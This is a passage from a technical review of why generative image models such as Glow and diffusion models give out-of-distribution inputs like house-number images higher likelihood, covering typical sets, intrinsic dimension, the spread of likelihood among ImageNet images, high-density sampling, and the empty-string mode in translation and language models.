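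The mixture proves that the combination is possible, but it does not reproduce the size of the real gap. If the spread shrinks by a factor of σ/ε in each of k lost dimensions, the density ratio is about δ(σ/ε)^k. To match Glow's ratio of 10⁹⁹⁴ with the mass of 10⁻³⁰⁷ from the imaginary generator, (σ/ε)^k has to be 10¹³⁰¹. With σ/ε = 100, SVHN would need about 650 fewer dimensions than CIFAR-10. Yet Kim and colleagues cite estimates, based on distances between neighbouring images, that put CIFAR-10 at 11 or 26 dimensions, depending on the method, and SVHN at 7 or 19. Such methods tend to underestimate high dimensions, but a difference of 4 or 7 is very far from 650. The real datasets probably differ less in their number of dimensions than in how far their images spread along each of many directions, which is better measured by entropy.

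Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension from the trained model itself, because methods that compare neighbouring samples need samples near the OOD input, and the model never generates any. For a flow, they take the Jacobian matrix of the map from latent space to images and count the singular values above a threshold. Each one corresponds to a direction in which a small latent change visibly alters the image. For a diffusion model, they make many slightly noisy copies of the image and count the directions in which the model pushes them back. Those directions point off the manifold, so subtracting the count from d gives the dimension. They set the thresholds using only training data.

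The detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its estimated dimension are high enough. High likelihood with low dimension suggests that the input lies in a tiny region of high density. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.073 with likelihood alone to 0.951 with the detector. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, it rose from 0.063 to 0.936 for the flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 for a diffusion model. Both CIFAR-10 models did less well on CelebA, with an AUROC of about 0.65.

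The table compares this detector with other corrections for simplicity, including on the reversed pair, where plain likelihood already works:

| Score and who tested it | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Complexity-corrected score, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Complexity-corrected score, Osada and colleagues | 0.941 | 0.081 |
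| Complexity-based score, Kim and Yoon | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| Ratio to a background model, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Complexity and latent density in Glow, Osada and colleagues | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.936 | 0.987 |

Subtracting complexity, or dividing by a background model, can thus improve detection in one direction and worsen it in the other. Osada and colleagues avoid this by fitting a density to pairs of complexity and latent density from the training data, so that unusual combinations stand out in either direction. Teams also report very different results for nominally similar scores, from 0.081 to 0.991 on the reversed pair, presumably largely because they used different flows and compressors.

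The figures for the two-threshold detector are somewhat generous. For each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues choose the pair of thresholds that catches the most OOD inputs, which requires having the OOD data. One threshold can also be set so low that it has no effect, so the detector can never score worse than likelihood alone. This is why the two scores are identical on the reversed pair. Even so, the detector could not reach an AUROC of 0.936 unless the estimated dimensions of house numbers were lower than those of CIFAR-10 images.

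### Tabular data and the role of dimension

Kim and colleagues offer two reasons why the anomaly was so rare in their 47 tabular datasets: low dimension and weak correlation between features.

They also use the entropy identity to prove a theorem about dimension. Suppose the in-distribution data have independent coordinates, the model is nearly perfect, and the entropy of the OOD inputs is lower than that of the in-distribution data by more than the divergence between the two. The lower bound on the likelihood gap then becomes more negative in proportion to the number of dimensions. Because the theorem assumes the entropy condition, it describes how dimension worsens an existing anomaly and doesn't explain how one arises.

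In the concentric Gaussians example, the entropies and divergence determine whether likelihood ranks OOD inputs above or below the training data, and dimension amplifies that ranking. If the OOD inputs have half the variance of the training data, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.39 in one dimension, about 0.03 in 30 dimensions and practically 0 in 3,072. If the training and OOD distributions are swapped, the figures are 0.61, 0.97 and practically 1. Each coordinate adds a small average difference in log-likelihood in the same direction, so the average gap grows in proportion to d, while the spread grows only as √d.

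Kim and colleagues observed this pattern in real images. They used independent component analysis, which re-expresses images in terms of nearly independent features, and trained RealNVP on different numbers of these components:

| Trained on, tested on | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
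| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.998 | 0.948 |

With fewer components, every score moved towards 0.5, but none crossed it. At 30 dimensions, a normal size for a table, SVHN still had the higher likelihood under all three models of more complex images. Low dimension alone therefore can't explain why likelihood reaches an average AUROC of 0.86 on tabular data. High dimension alone doesn't cause the anomaly either, since the tabular dataset with the most features, 1,555 for internet advertisements, had an AUROC of 0.875. Its score fell to 0.818 when it was reduced to 500 components, then rose again to 0.858 at 450.

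To gauge correlation, Kim and colleagues use the ratio of intrinsic dimension to the number of coordinates. It is at most 2% for four standard image datasets but 39–81% for the four tabular ones they list. Likelihood did not rank among the top two methods on 28 tabular datasets, and they report that 82% of these had a ratio below 50%. That figure means little without the corresponding one for the other 19 datasets, which their table omits.

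A simpler possibility is that the anomalies in many tables are more varied than the normal records, as faults and frauds often are. They would then have higher entropy, and the identity would imply that likelihood works regardless of the number of features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the entropies compare in real data of this kind.

One of Kim and colleagues' synthetic experiments points towards model error instead. They trained flows on a Gaussian and tested them on another with the same entropy but a different mean, in 10 to 15,000 dimensions. A perfect model would give its own data the higher average likelihood, because the entropies cancel and leave only the divergence between the two Gaussians. But in most settings, the AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension increased. It did not fall when the flow's networks used a smooth activation function (the hyperbolic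 tangent) instead of a piecewise linear one. Neither entropy nor high-dimensional geometry can explain that difference, and Kim and colleagues decline to attribute the failure to dimension alone.

### Simple inputs and the true density

Simplicity predicts which inputs will score highly, but it does not by itself make an input probable. A model of fair coin tosses gives all heads the same probability as any other sequence of the same length, although all heads is by far the easiest to compress. Similarly, a perfect model of uniform random noise would give a grey square and a screen of static equal density. Simple inputs gain likelihood only when the model has learned a regularity that they show more strongly than the training data do. For the coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time, the regularity is that heads are more common than tails, and for photographs it is that neighbouring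 pixels are similar.

The typical-set explanation can include all of this if the regularity holds in the true distribution even for images very unlike ordinary photographs. A perfect model would then give very smooth images a high density, just as a perfect model of the biased coin gives all heads a high probability. The entropy account needs the same assumption when applied to a perfect model.

Supporters of the estimation-error explanation can accept the same measurements and reject that assumption. On this view, the model wrongly extends the regularity to places where it has no data, and the local correlations that Kirichenko and colleagues describe determine where the errors occur. Kamkari and colleagues, who hold a similar position, criticise the entropy and typical-set accounts for assuming, sometimes implicitly, that the two kinds of image overlap.

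Corrections for simplicity also cannot show whether a perfect model would assign the same excess density to simple images. Subtracting file size, dividing by a background model or adding a threshold on dimension would each offset the excess in either case.

Whether a perfect model would assign house numbers lower likelihood than photographs depends on the share of house numbers in the true distribution. If a fraction w of the images from the CIFAR-10 distribution were like those in SVHN, the divergence of SVHN from that distribution could not exceed −log w. The entropy identity implies that house numbers get lower likelihood only if this divergence exceeds the difference in entropy, which is about 4,300 bits per image if Glow's figures are close to the entropies. The fraction would therefore have to be below about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰.

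## How widely likelihood varies among real images

The typical-set explanation assumes that the log-likelihoods of ordinary images cluster near one value, so an input with a much higher log-likelihood is unusual, as the origin is for a high-dimensional Gaussian. If the log-likelihoods of ordinary images instead vary widely, an image of a house number can have a much higher likelihood than the average photograph and still be within the ordinary range.

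### What concentration requires

Humplik and Tkačik (2017), in *Probabilistic models for neural populations that naturally capture global coupling and criticality*, state the condition for a system of N parts, in their case nerve cells in the retina. The standard deviation of log p(x), divided by N, must shrink to zero as N grows. Independent parts meet this condition, as in the coin example, because this ratio then shrinks as 1/√N. Groups of dependent parts also meet it if the groups are independent of each other and their number grows in proportion to N.

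A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 coordinates. If they were independent and Gaussian, the standard deviation of the log-likelihood would be 0.016 bits per dimension. For any log-concave density with that many dimensions, it would be at most 0.023.

Humplik and Tkačik also argue that if the spread does not shrink, the system cannot consist of many independent parts. This lack of independence seems plausible for photographs, since contrast, focus and the amount of empty sky affect a large share of the pixels at once.

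### The specific heat of woodland photographs

In *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008), Stephens, Mora and colleagues measured how widely probability varies among small image patches, without training a model. They took 45 photographs of woods in a New Jersey park and reduced every pixel to black or white, so a patch of 4 by 4 pixels had 65,536 possible patterns. The photographs supplied about three million patches, enough to estimate the probability of each pattern by counting.

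They analysed these probabilities with a method from physics, where a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). They defined a patch's energy as its negative log-probability, so real patches correspond to T = 1. Changing the temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Low temperatures favour the most common patterns, solid black and solid white, and high temperatures make all patterns more equally likely. The heat capacity measures how quickly entropy rises with temperature. It equals the variance of the energy divided by T², so at T = 1 it is the variance of log-probability among real patches.

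The specific heat is the heat capacity per pixel. If distant pixels were nearly independent, the variance would grow in proportion to the number of pixels and the specific heat would level off. Instead, its peak grew and moved towards T = 1 as the patches went from 4 to 9 to 16 pixels. The Ising model, a textbook model of a magnet, shows a similar but weaker pattern at the same patch sizes. Its specific heat is known to grow without limit at the critical temperature, where the magnet changes phase. Stephens and colleagues concluded that natural images are close to such a critical point and that their log-probabilities have an extremely broad distribution. *Statistical Thermodynamics of Natural Images* (2013), the published version, adds that the approach to typicality is therefore slow.

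The Ising model's specific heat grows only as the logarithm of N, so the standard deviation of the log-probability per pixel shrinks as √(log N / N), and the log-probabilities do eventually concentrate. According to Humplik and Tkačik, the shrinkage stops only in the extreme case where the probabilities follow Zipf's law, with the k-th most common pattern having a probability proportional to 1/k. In that case, there is no clearly definable typical set.

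A second measurement by Stephens and colleagues points towards that extreme case. For patches of 8 to 50 pixels, they counted the patterns above each level of probability and plotted the logarithm of this count against energy. The plot was nearly a straight line with a slope of 1, so patterns half as probable are about twice as numerous. Every level of log-probability then has roughly the same total probability, so no level is typical.

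However, 50 black-or-white pixels have over 10¹⁵ possible patterns, and three million samples can cover only the most common ones, so the line is most reliable at its high-probability end. *Signatures of criticality arise from random subsampling in simple population models* also finds a growing specific heat in a simple model of retinal cells, so the growth does not prove that there is a critical point. For the typical set, the breadth matters more than its cause. The larger uncertainty is whether a result from a few dozen black-or-white pixels holds for thousands of coordinates.

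### A normalised density for ImageNet

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) used a learned density to measure how widely likelihood varies among whole images. Their network takes a noisy image y and the variance t of the noise, and returns an energy U(y, t), which estimates −log p for images with that much noise. Setting t to zero gives the density of clean images.

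Ordinary diffusion training fits only the gradient of the energy with respect to the image, which describes how density changes nearby. Guth and colleagues demonstrate a limitation of this training with an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The samples lie on two shells, at radii of about 32 and 126, with no data between them. Training therefore doesn't determine how much denser one shell is than the other, and the learned density ratio changes each time the network is retrained.

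Dual score matching adds a second target, the derivative of the energy with respect to the noise level t. With enough noise the two shells merge, so the noisier images connect their densities. At the highest noise level, the distribution is almost exactly a Gaussian with variance t_max. Its average energy is (d/2) log(2πe t_max), which fixes the one remaining constant. Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extend the method to other kinds of noise. They explain that the second target conserves probability mass across noise levels, so one constant works for all of them.

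On colour ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, the model of Guth and colleagues averages 3.36 bits per dimension, comparable to the best published results. They also trained a greyscale version and computed the log-probabilities of all 50,000 test images in decibels per dimension, where ten decibels correspond to a factor of ten in density for every coordinate. The test images spanned 34.4 decibels, or 11.4 bits, per dimension, so the most likely image had about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the density of the least likely.

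The log-probabilities have a long tail towards high values and closely fit a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that usually describes the maximum of many random numbers. The fitted scale of 3.17 decibels implies a standard deviation of 4.07 decibels, or 1.35 bits, per dimension. That is about 85 times the standard deviation for independent Gaussian coordinates. It also exceeds the 1.02 bits for a single Gaussian coordinate, so averaging over 4,096 pixels has produced no visible concentration.

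The most likely images show small objects on a blank, often white, background, and the least likely are filled with dense, detailed texture. Brightness has little effect on an image's probability, but higher contrast lowers it. Images as improbable as the textured ones appear in the dataset only because there are so many possible images like them. As with the woodland patches, the greater number of possible images at lower densities almost cancels the difference in density.

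Guth and colleagues also blended pairs of images and measured the density of the results. For images of medium or high probability, the log-probability of the blend fell sharply below the weighted average of the two originals' log-probabilities, even when one image contributed only a little. This cannot happen with a log-concave density, so the theorem that guarantees concentration for such densities does not cover the model.

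If the Gumbel fit is right, these images also violate Shannon's rule that the smallest sets holding 99% and 50% of the probability have about the same size per dimension. In the fitted distribution, the 99% set extends down to 4.7 decibels and the 50% set only to 10.7. The volume of the 99% set is therefore larger by about 2 bits per dimension, a factor of roughly 10²⁴⁶⁰.

### The spread and the SVHN gap

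The gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is enormous by the standard of a Gaussian shell but ordinary by the standard of ImageNet:

| Quantity | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation, independent Gaussian coordinates (d = 4,096) | 0.016 |
| Largest possible standard deviation, log-concave density (d = 4,096) | 0.023 |
| Average likelihood advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 in Glow | 1.075 |
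| Standard deviation, greyscale ImageNet, Guth and colleagues | 1.35 |
| Full range of the 50,000 ImageNet test images | 11.4 |

An advantage of 1.075 bits is 0.8 standard deviations of the ImageNet distribution. By the Gumbel fit, about 18% of the test images have at least that large an advantage over the test-set average. A band centred on the entropy would have to extend 2.6 bits per dimension on either side to hold 95% of the images.

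The comparison mixes two models and two datasets, and CIFAR-10 may well vary less than ImageNet. The AUROC of 0.075 that Choi, Jang and Alemi got with Glow in 2018 gives a rough figure for CIFAR-10. If the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both normally distributed, the gap between their means is 1.44 times √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. The square root is then about 0.75 bits per dimension, assuming that the two research groups' Glow models behave alike. If CIFAR-10 varies at least as much as SVHN, its standard deviation is between 0.53 and 0.75, and the average SVHN image lies 1.4 to 2 of these standard deviations above the average CIFAR-10 image.

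On either estimate, many images of house numbers have the same likelihoods as some ordinary photographs. The typical set must cover a wide range of likelihoods to include the photographs, so it also includes simple images of other kinds. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) shows that altered versions of other datasets can have a distribution of likelihoods similar to that of CIFAR-10 test images under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also found in 2019 that the likelihoods of CIFAR images and faces overlapped too much for a Glow trained on faces to reject the CIFAR images reliably.

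A wide spread also weakens the typical-set explanation of why the model never generates house numbers, which is that hardly any probability mass lies at likelihoods as high as theirs. If several per cent of ordinary images have likelihoods that high, the mass at that level is far from negligible. Almost all of it must belong to other images, perhaps aeroplanes against a clear sky, and likelihood alone cannot separate those from house numbers.

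### Narrow distributions inside a wide one

A defender of the typical-set explanation can reply that log-likelihoods may concentrate within each kind of image even if they don't across the whole collection. The mixtures of two coins and of two contrast levels both behave this way.

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, argue that such mixing is a common source of broad distributions. They note that most systems have narrow distributions of log-probability, but a hidden variable that shifts the average from one group to another can combine many narrow distributions into a wide one, with no need for a critical point. In their main example, word frequency, the hidden variable is part of speech, which accounts for 58% of the variance in the log-probability of words. Conjunctions, for instance, are fewer and more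 common than nouns.

Contrast could do the same for images. If each image were Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, its average negative log-density in bits per dimension would be log₂ s plus a constant. A spread of 1.35 bits would then require contrast to vary typically by a factor of only about 2.5. Guth and colleagues mention a similar model that produces a Gumbel distribution, in which images lie in random directions from the origin at distances that follow an exponential distribution. All images at the same distance have equal density. The model predicts a Gumbel scale of 4.34 decibels, somewhat above the measured 3.17.

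In such a mixture, a group's density depends far more on its volume than on how common it is. With 4,096 coordinates, making a group a million times rarer lowers its log-density by only 0.005 bits per dimension, while halving its size in every dimension raises it by 1 bit per dimension. Guth and colleagues think this is why models can assign higher probability to out-of-distribution inputs.

However, the groups would have to be narrower than everyday categories. Guth and colleagues also trained models on CelebA, which contains only faces, and found the same skewed shape, with some low-likelihood outliers. On CIFAR-10, the outliers had high likelihood and were greyscale photographs, whose three colour channels are identical. A detector would flag these images as too likely even though they are in-distribution.

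If the groups are fine enough, log-likelihoods will always concentrate within each one, so the reply can defend the theorem. The reply doesn't show that the detector works, because a typicality test would then have to identify which group an input belongs to. The detector of Osada, Takahashi and Nishide comes close to doing this by using an image's latent density together with its complexity.

### Errors in the learned spread

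All the ImageNet figures come from a trained network, and Guth and colleagues do not guarantee that it is accurate. They did check its stability by training two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images. The log-probabilities from the two networks differed by only around 0.1 decibels per dimension, about a fortieth of the standard deviation. This rules out chance effects of the training set but not an error that both networks share.

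Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from other models in *Shaping Useful Noise*. They write that "natural images do not occupy a single typical likelihood level", and ask whether synthetic images are better for training vision networks if they cover the same range. For nine synthetic datasets, they measured how far the distribution of log-probabilities under the model of Guth and colleagues differed from ImageNet's. Networks trained on datasets that matched ImageNet more closely tended to classify real photographs more accurately (a rank correlation of −0.87 between mismatch and accuracy). Choosing only the most likely images from a common pool made the sample less varied, reducing the effective number of image classes from 116 to 83, while choosing images to match the ImageNet distribution raised it to 128.

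When Choi, Torralba and colleagues replaced the model with a normalizing flow or a diffusion model's likelihood bound, the ranking of the nine datasets hardly changed, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. But they calibrated each model against its own ImageNet scores, so the models agree on the order of the datasets, not necessarily on the width of the distribution in bits. Nine datasets is also a small sample, and FID, an older measure based on image features, predicted accuracy almost as well.

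Whole-number pixel values probably exaggerate the upper end of the range, because a continuous density can become extremely high on a white background where every pixel has the same value. A density above 8 bits, or 24.1 decibels, per dimension would correspond to a probability greater than 1 for the stored image. By the Gumbel fit, about 1% of the test images exceed that limit. Capping their densities at the limit would reduce the standard deviation only from 1.35 to 1.31 bits, though the densities of partly blank images below the limit may be inflated too.

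There is also a limit to how much of the spread model error can explain. If a model's density integrates to 1, the ratio of its density to the true one averages at most 1 over real images. The model can therefore overstate the density by a factor of ten or more for at most a tenth of them. If the true log-density were the same for all photographs, it would have to be at least as high as the 90th percentile of the model's log-densities for real images, apart from a negligible correction. That percentile is 1.8 bits per dimension above the model's average. The true entropy of greyscale ImageNet images would then be at most 2.4 bits per dimension, compared with the 4.2 that Guth and colleagues estimate.

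A saving of that size looks unlikely. In their comparison of models on colour images, the best model averages 2.99 bits per dimension, only 0.37 below their own. But they also cite reductions of more than 2 bits in work on models of discrete pixel values, and their own density is only approximately normalised. The bound therefore makes true concentration improbable but doesn't rule it out.

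## What lies in the densest regions of trained models

An image of a house number can have a likelihood within the range of ordinary photographs, but the density at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is far higher than at any sample. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) asked whether diffusion models have regions far denser than any sample. Ordinary sampling would never reach such regions, so they built a sampler that targets high density.

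### Tracking likelihood during sampling

A diffusion model's network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, at every noise level. The probability-flow ODE gives an image's likelihood, but computing it requires second derivatives, which take about twice as much computation as the score. A stochastic sampler instead adds fresh noise at every step. It often produces better images, but there was no way to track their likelihood.

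Karczewski and colleagues proved that the log-density changes along a stochastic path according to

d log p = −(f D + ½ g² |s|²) dt + g s · dW

Here s is the score, D is the number of coordinates, dW is the random noise of that step, and f and g come from the noise schedule. The sampler already has all of these values, so it can track the likelihood without extra evaluations of the model.

The formula is exact only for the true score. With a network's estimate, the tracked value is too high on average, by an amount that depends on the squared error of the score, while the evidence lower bound is too low on average. These two average errors add up to the measurable average gap between the two values, so neither can exceed it. For two CIFAR-10 models, the tracked values had correlations of 0.996 and 0.999 with the ODE's likelihoods, and were higher by 0.14 and 0.07 bits per dimension.

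These checks average over images the model generates, so they don't cover images it never generates. Karczewski and colleagues compared those images with ordinary samples using the ODE's likelihood, which gives the model's own density correctly even where it is a poor estimate of the true density.

### A sampler that seeks high density

The high-density sampler works in three steps:

1. Choose a threshold noise level t.
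2. Start from pure noise and sample as usual until the noise has fallen to t. The result is a half-finished image x_t.
3. Finish the image by following dy = (f y − g² s) ds down to zero noise, without adding any randomness.

The stochastic sampler has the same drift as step 3 but adds noise that counteracts it. The probability-flow ODE adds no noise but uses only half the score. The new sampler uses the full score, which moves samples towards high density, and adds no noise to counteract it.

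For Gaussian data, step 3 ends at the most probable clean image given x_t, up to a small error. Karczewski and colleagues also derived an equation that tracks this mode for other data, provided the mode moves smoothly. On CIFAR-10, each step of that equation would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as evaluating the score, and for images of 256 by 256 pixels, about 400,000 times as much. The practical sampler is therefore a heuristic, and even denser images may exist.

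The heuristic works well. For each of several noise levels, they compared the high-density image with 512 ordinary completions of the same x_t, and no completion had a higher density given x_t. Complete samples differ greatly too. The table gives their average bits per dimension, with the standard deviation among ordinary samples:

| Training data | Ordinary samples | High-density samples, range over thresholds | Gap in standard deviations of ordinary samples |
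|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 ± 0.42 | 2.65 to 0.24 | 4.3 to 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 ± 0.81 | −2.10 to −2.74 | 6.5 to 7.3 |
| FFHQ (faces), 256 by 256 pixels | 1.01 ± 0.41 | −2.58 to −4.01 | 8.8 to 12.2 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.77 ± 0.23 | −0.66 to −1.15 | 6.2 to 8.3 |

The largest gap on CIFAR-10 is 4.2 bits per dimension, a factor of about 10³⁸⁸⁴ in density. Trained diffusion models therefore have regions far denser than anything they normally generate. Glow's advantage for SVHN is much smaller, at 1.075 bits per dimension. That would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the CIFAR-10 samples here, though Glow is a different model.

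The table also shows that a model's own samples vary widely in log-likelihood. For a log-concave density with 3,072 coordinates, the standard deviation would be at most 0.026 bits per dimension, but for the CIFAR-10 samples it is 0.42. A mismatch between real images and a model whose own samples concentrate therefore does not fully explain the wide spread that Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli found among real ImageNet photographs.

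On the usual scale of 256 pixel levels, the negative figures would correspond to a probability above 1 for a stored image, which is impossible. If the FFHQ model had to assign probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values, the gap would therefore be at most about 1 bit per dimension instead of 5. The CIFAR-10 figures are all positive, so this limit doesn't affect them.

### Blank images, cartoons and blur

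The high-density sampler produces blank images when it takes over at high noise levels, cartoon-like drawings at moderate levels, and blurry images at low levels. The training data contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion v2.1, which runs the diffusion process on a compressed representation of the image, also produces cartoons and blurry images, even when prompted for a photo.

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred each of 192 test images from FFHQ at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. A Gaussian with the same frequency statistics as photographs would show the same trend, because blurring shrinks every frequency component towards zero, but its gaps would be smaller than those in the table.

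Across all 1,344 sharp and blurred images, log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.97 with information content, measured by PNG file size. Six in seven of these images were blurred, and blurring both shrinks the file and raises the likelihood. The correlation therefore largely reflects the difference between sharp and blurred versions of the same photographs, and it probably overstates how well file size predicts likelihood among ordinary photographs.

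*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) reports a later measurement that avoids this problem, made with a diffusion model of ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels. The correlation between negative log-density and PNG size reached 84%, compared with 29% for a recent estimate of local intrinsic dimension. The correlation was strongest at an intermediate noise level, where the signal is somewhat stronger than the noise. So density tracks visible detail better when a little noise hides the finest texture.

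### Choosing the density of a sample

The 2025 paper also turns density into a control. Its method, Density Guidance, multiplies the score at each sampling step by

1 + √(2D) Φ⁻¹(q) / |σ s|²

where σ is the current noise level and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to quantile q of a normal distribution. Setting q above one half gives smoother images and setting it below one half gives more detailed ones. For Gaussian noise, |σ s|² is close to D. With 3,072 coordinates and q = 0.99, the multiplier is then about 1.06, so a 6% stronger score is enough to move a sample to the top of the ordinary range.

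These images still look realistic. Karczewski and colleagues describe a continuum in which images are broken at extremely low density, become smoother as density increases within the range of ordinary samples, and turn into sketches or blurs far above that range. They also warn that a network's predictions are accurate only for typical inputs, which limits how much one can learn about real photographs from its density in the extreme regions.

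The ordinary range of log-likelihood varies with an image's subject. ImageNet's fox and whistle images, for example, have clearly different log-likelihood distributions under the same model. Density Guidance therefore sets the quantile relative to the requested subject, without estimating a separate distribution for every class or text prompt.

### Sketches and a model's own samples

Some real images also have high density, even though nobody selected them for it. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) needed a measure of how unusual an image is so that they could generate unusual examples of familiar categories. For 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a diffusion model's likelihood estimate agreed poorly with two standard measures based on neighbouring images. They then tried DenseFlow, a normalizing flow with an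 exact likelihood. Its negative log-likelihood, presumably in bits per dimension, averaged 3.4 for ImageNet photographs, 2.5 for artistic renditions and 1.2 for sketches.

Sketches have a likelihood advantage of 2.2, about twice that of SVHN under Glow and about 1.6 times the standard deviation that Guth and colleagues found among greyscale ImageNet photographs. Sketches may therefore have likelihoods similar to those of the plainest photographs, unlike the high-density sampler's output.

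An image can be in a sparse region of one space and a dense region of another. Sehwag and colleagues measured rarity by density in the feature space of an image classifier. Their method produced images that are rare by this measure, but DenseFlow scored them at 2.8, which puts them in a denser region of pixel space than ordinary photographs.

A model's own samples can be compared with OOD images without searching for dense regions or using unusual images. Kamkari and colleagues found that the samples had lower likelihoods than the OOD images, even under models trained on MNIST digits, which correctly give real MNIST images higher likelihoods than OOD images.

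For flows, they suggest an explanation based on work by Schirrmeister and colleagues. Sharp edges and other fine features are easy to predict in any natural image, so the latent coordinates that encode them are very close to zero. When the flow generates an image, it draws the same coordinates from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A generated image therefore has larger latent values than a real one, even if the two look alike.

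This agrees with the latent radii that Choi, Jang and Alemi measured in 2018, which were smaller for real images than for the flow's own samples. That difference alone would make the latent density of real images higher by roughly 0.04 to 0.31 bits per dimension. Part of the gap between where the model's density is highest and where its samples fall is therefore an ordinary mismatch between the model and its training data. Kamkari and colleagues do not settle the cause for diffusion models.

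### The most probable sentence

Language models allow a cleaner test because text is discrete. Each sentence has a probability, so rounding and changes of coordinates cannot create a peak, and an exact search can sometimes find the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran such a search on a model that translates English into German. Adding words to a translation can only lower its probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

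The model's most probable translation was an empty string for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences. For sentences longer than about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), it was almost always empty. Beam search, the usual method, keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step. It missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, yet it scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1, so the model was useful only because beam search often missed that translation.

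Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model was seriously wrong. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the search for the single most probable translation. They found that samples from translation models reproduce various statistics of the data well, while the output of beam search does not. The most probable translations together have so little probability mass that the mode is, in their words, "essentially arbitrary". This is close to the typical-set explanation, and the empty string corresponds to the all-black image.

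*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfect model can have a bad mode if its training data is contaminated. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, but a small share ε of the training examples is drawn evenly from ten bad texts. Each bad text has probability ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, so the bad texts are the most probable unless ε is below about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would have a bad mode but would almost never generate a bad text. With only 20 good texts, the bad texts would be the most probable only if ε were above one third.

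Measurements by Yoshida and colleagues support this account. For a Chinese–English translation model, the mode was the empty string for 57.7% of sentences, and more often for longer ones. The probability of the empty string fell as sentences got longer, but the number of acceptable translations grew faster than that probability fell, leaving less probability for each. When the researchers fixed the output length, the most probable translations were almost all fluent, provided the length was sufficient. They could test lengths only up to 12 tokens.

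LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, had an empty mode for 70.7% of prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that continues this work, reports that even with the empty output blocked, 17.2% of LLaMA's remaining modes were a LaTeX command that closes a block of code.

A mode can also be better than the samples. Yoshida and colleagues imagine perfect 100-word stories in which each word independently has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake. A typical story has about ten mistakes, and the chance of none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000 (they mistakenly give 10⁻¹⁰⁰). Yet the most probable individual stories have no mistakes. They are outside the typical set for the same reason as all heads from a biased coin, so being atypical does not make a text defective.

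### Typical text

Longer texts with excessively high probability are usually repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that beam search makes GPT-2 repeat itself. Several studies have found that the quality of generated text rises with its probability up to a point and then falls, according to *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026).

Meister and colleagues responded with locally typical sampling. According to *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024), the method ranks the possible next tokens at each step by how close their negative log-probability is to the entropy of the next-token distribution. It keeps the closest tokens until they hold a chosen share of the probability, then samples from them. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) writes the distance for a token t as | −log p(t) − H(p) |. This is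 the typicality score used for images, applied to a single token.

This rule can exclude the most likely token. Suppose one token has probability 0.4 and twelve others have 0.05 each. The entropy is 3.12 bits. The likely token has a negative log-probability of 1.32 bits, 1.80 below the entropy, and each of the others has 4.32 bits, 1.20 above it. If the kept tokens must have a total probability of at least one half, the rule keeps ten of the unlikely tokens and drops the likely one.

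But choosing typical tokens doesn't guarantee a typical sequence, which also needs unlikely tokens at the right rate. For the coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time, the surprisal of a head is 0.40 bits from the entropy and that of a tail is 1.19 bits from it. If the kept tokens must cover at least 70% of the probability, the method keeps only heads and generates the all-heads sequence that the typical set was meant to exclude.

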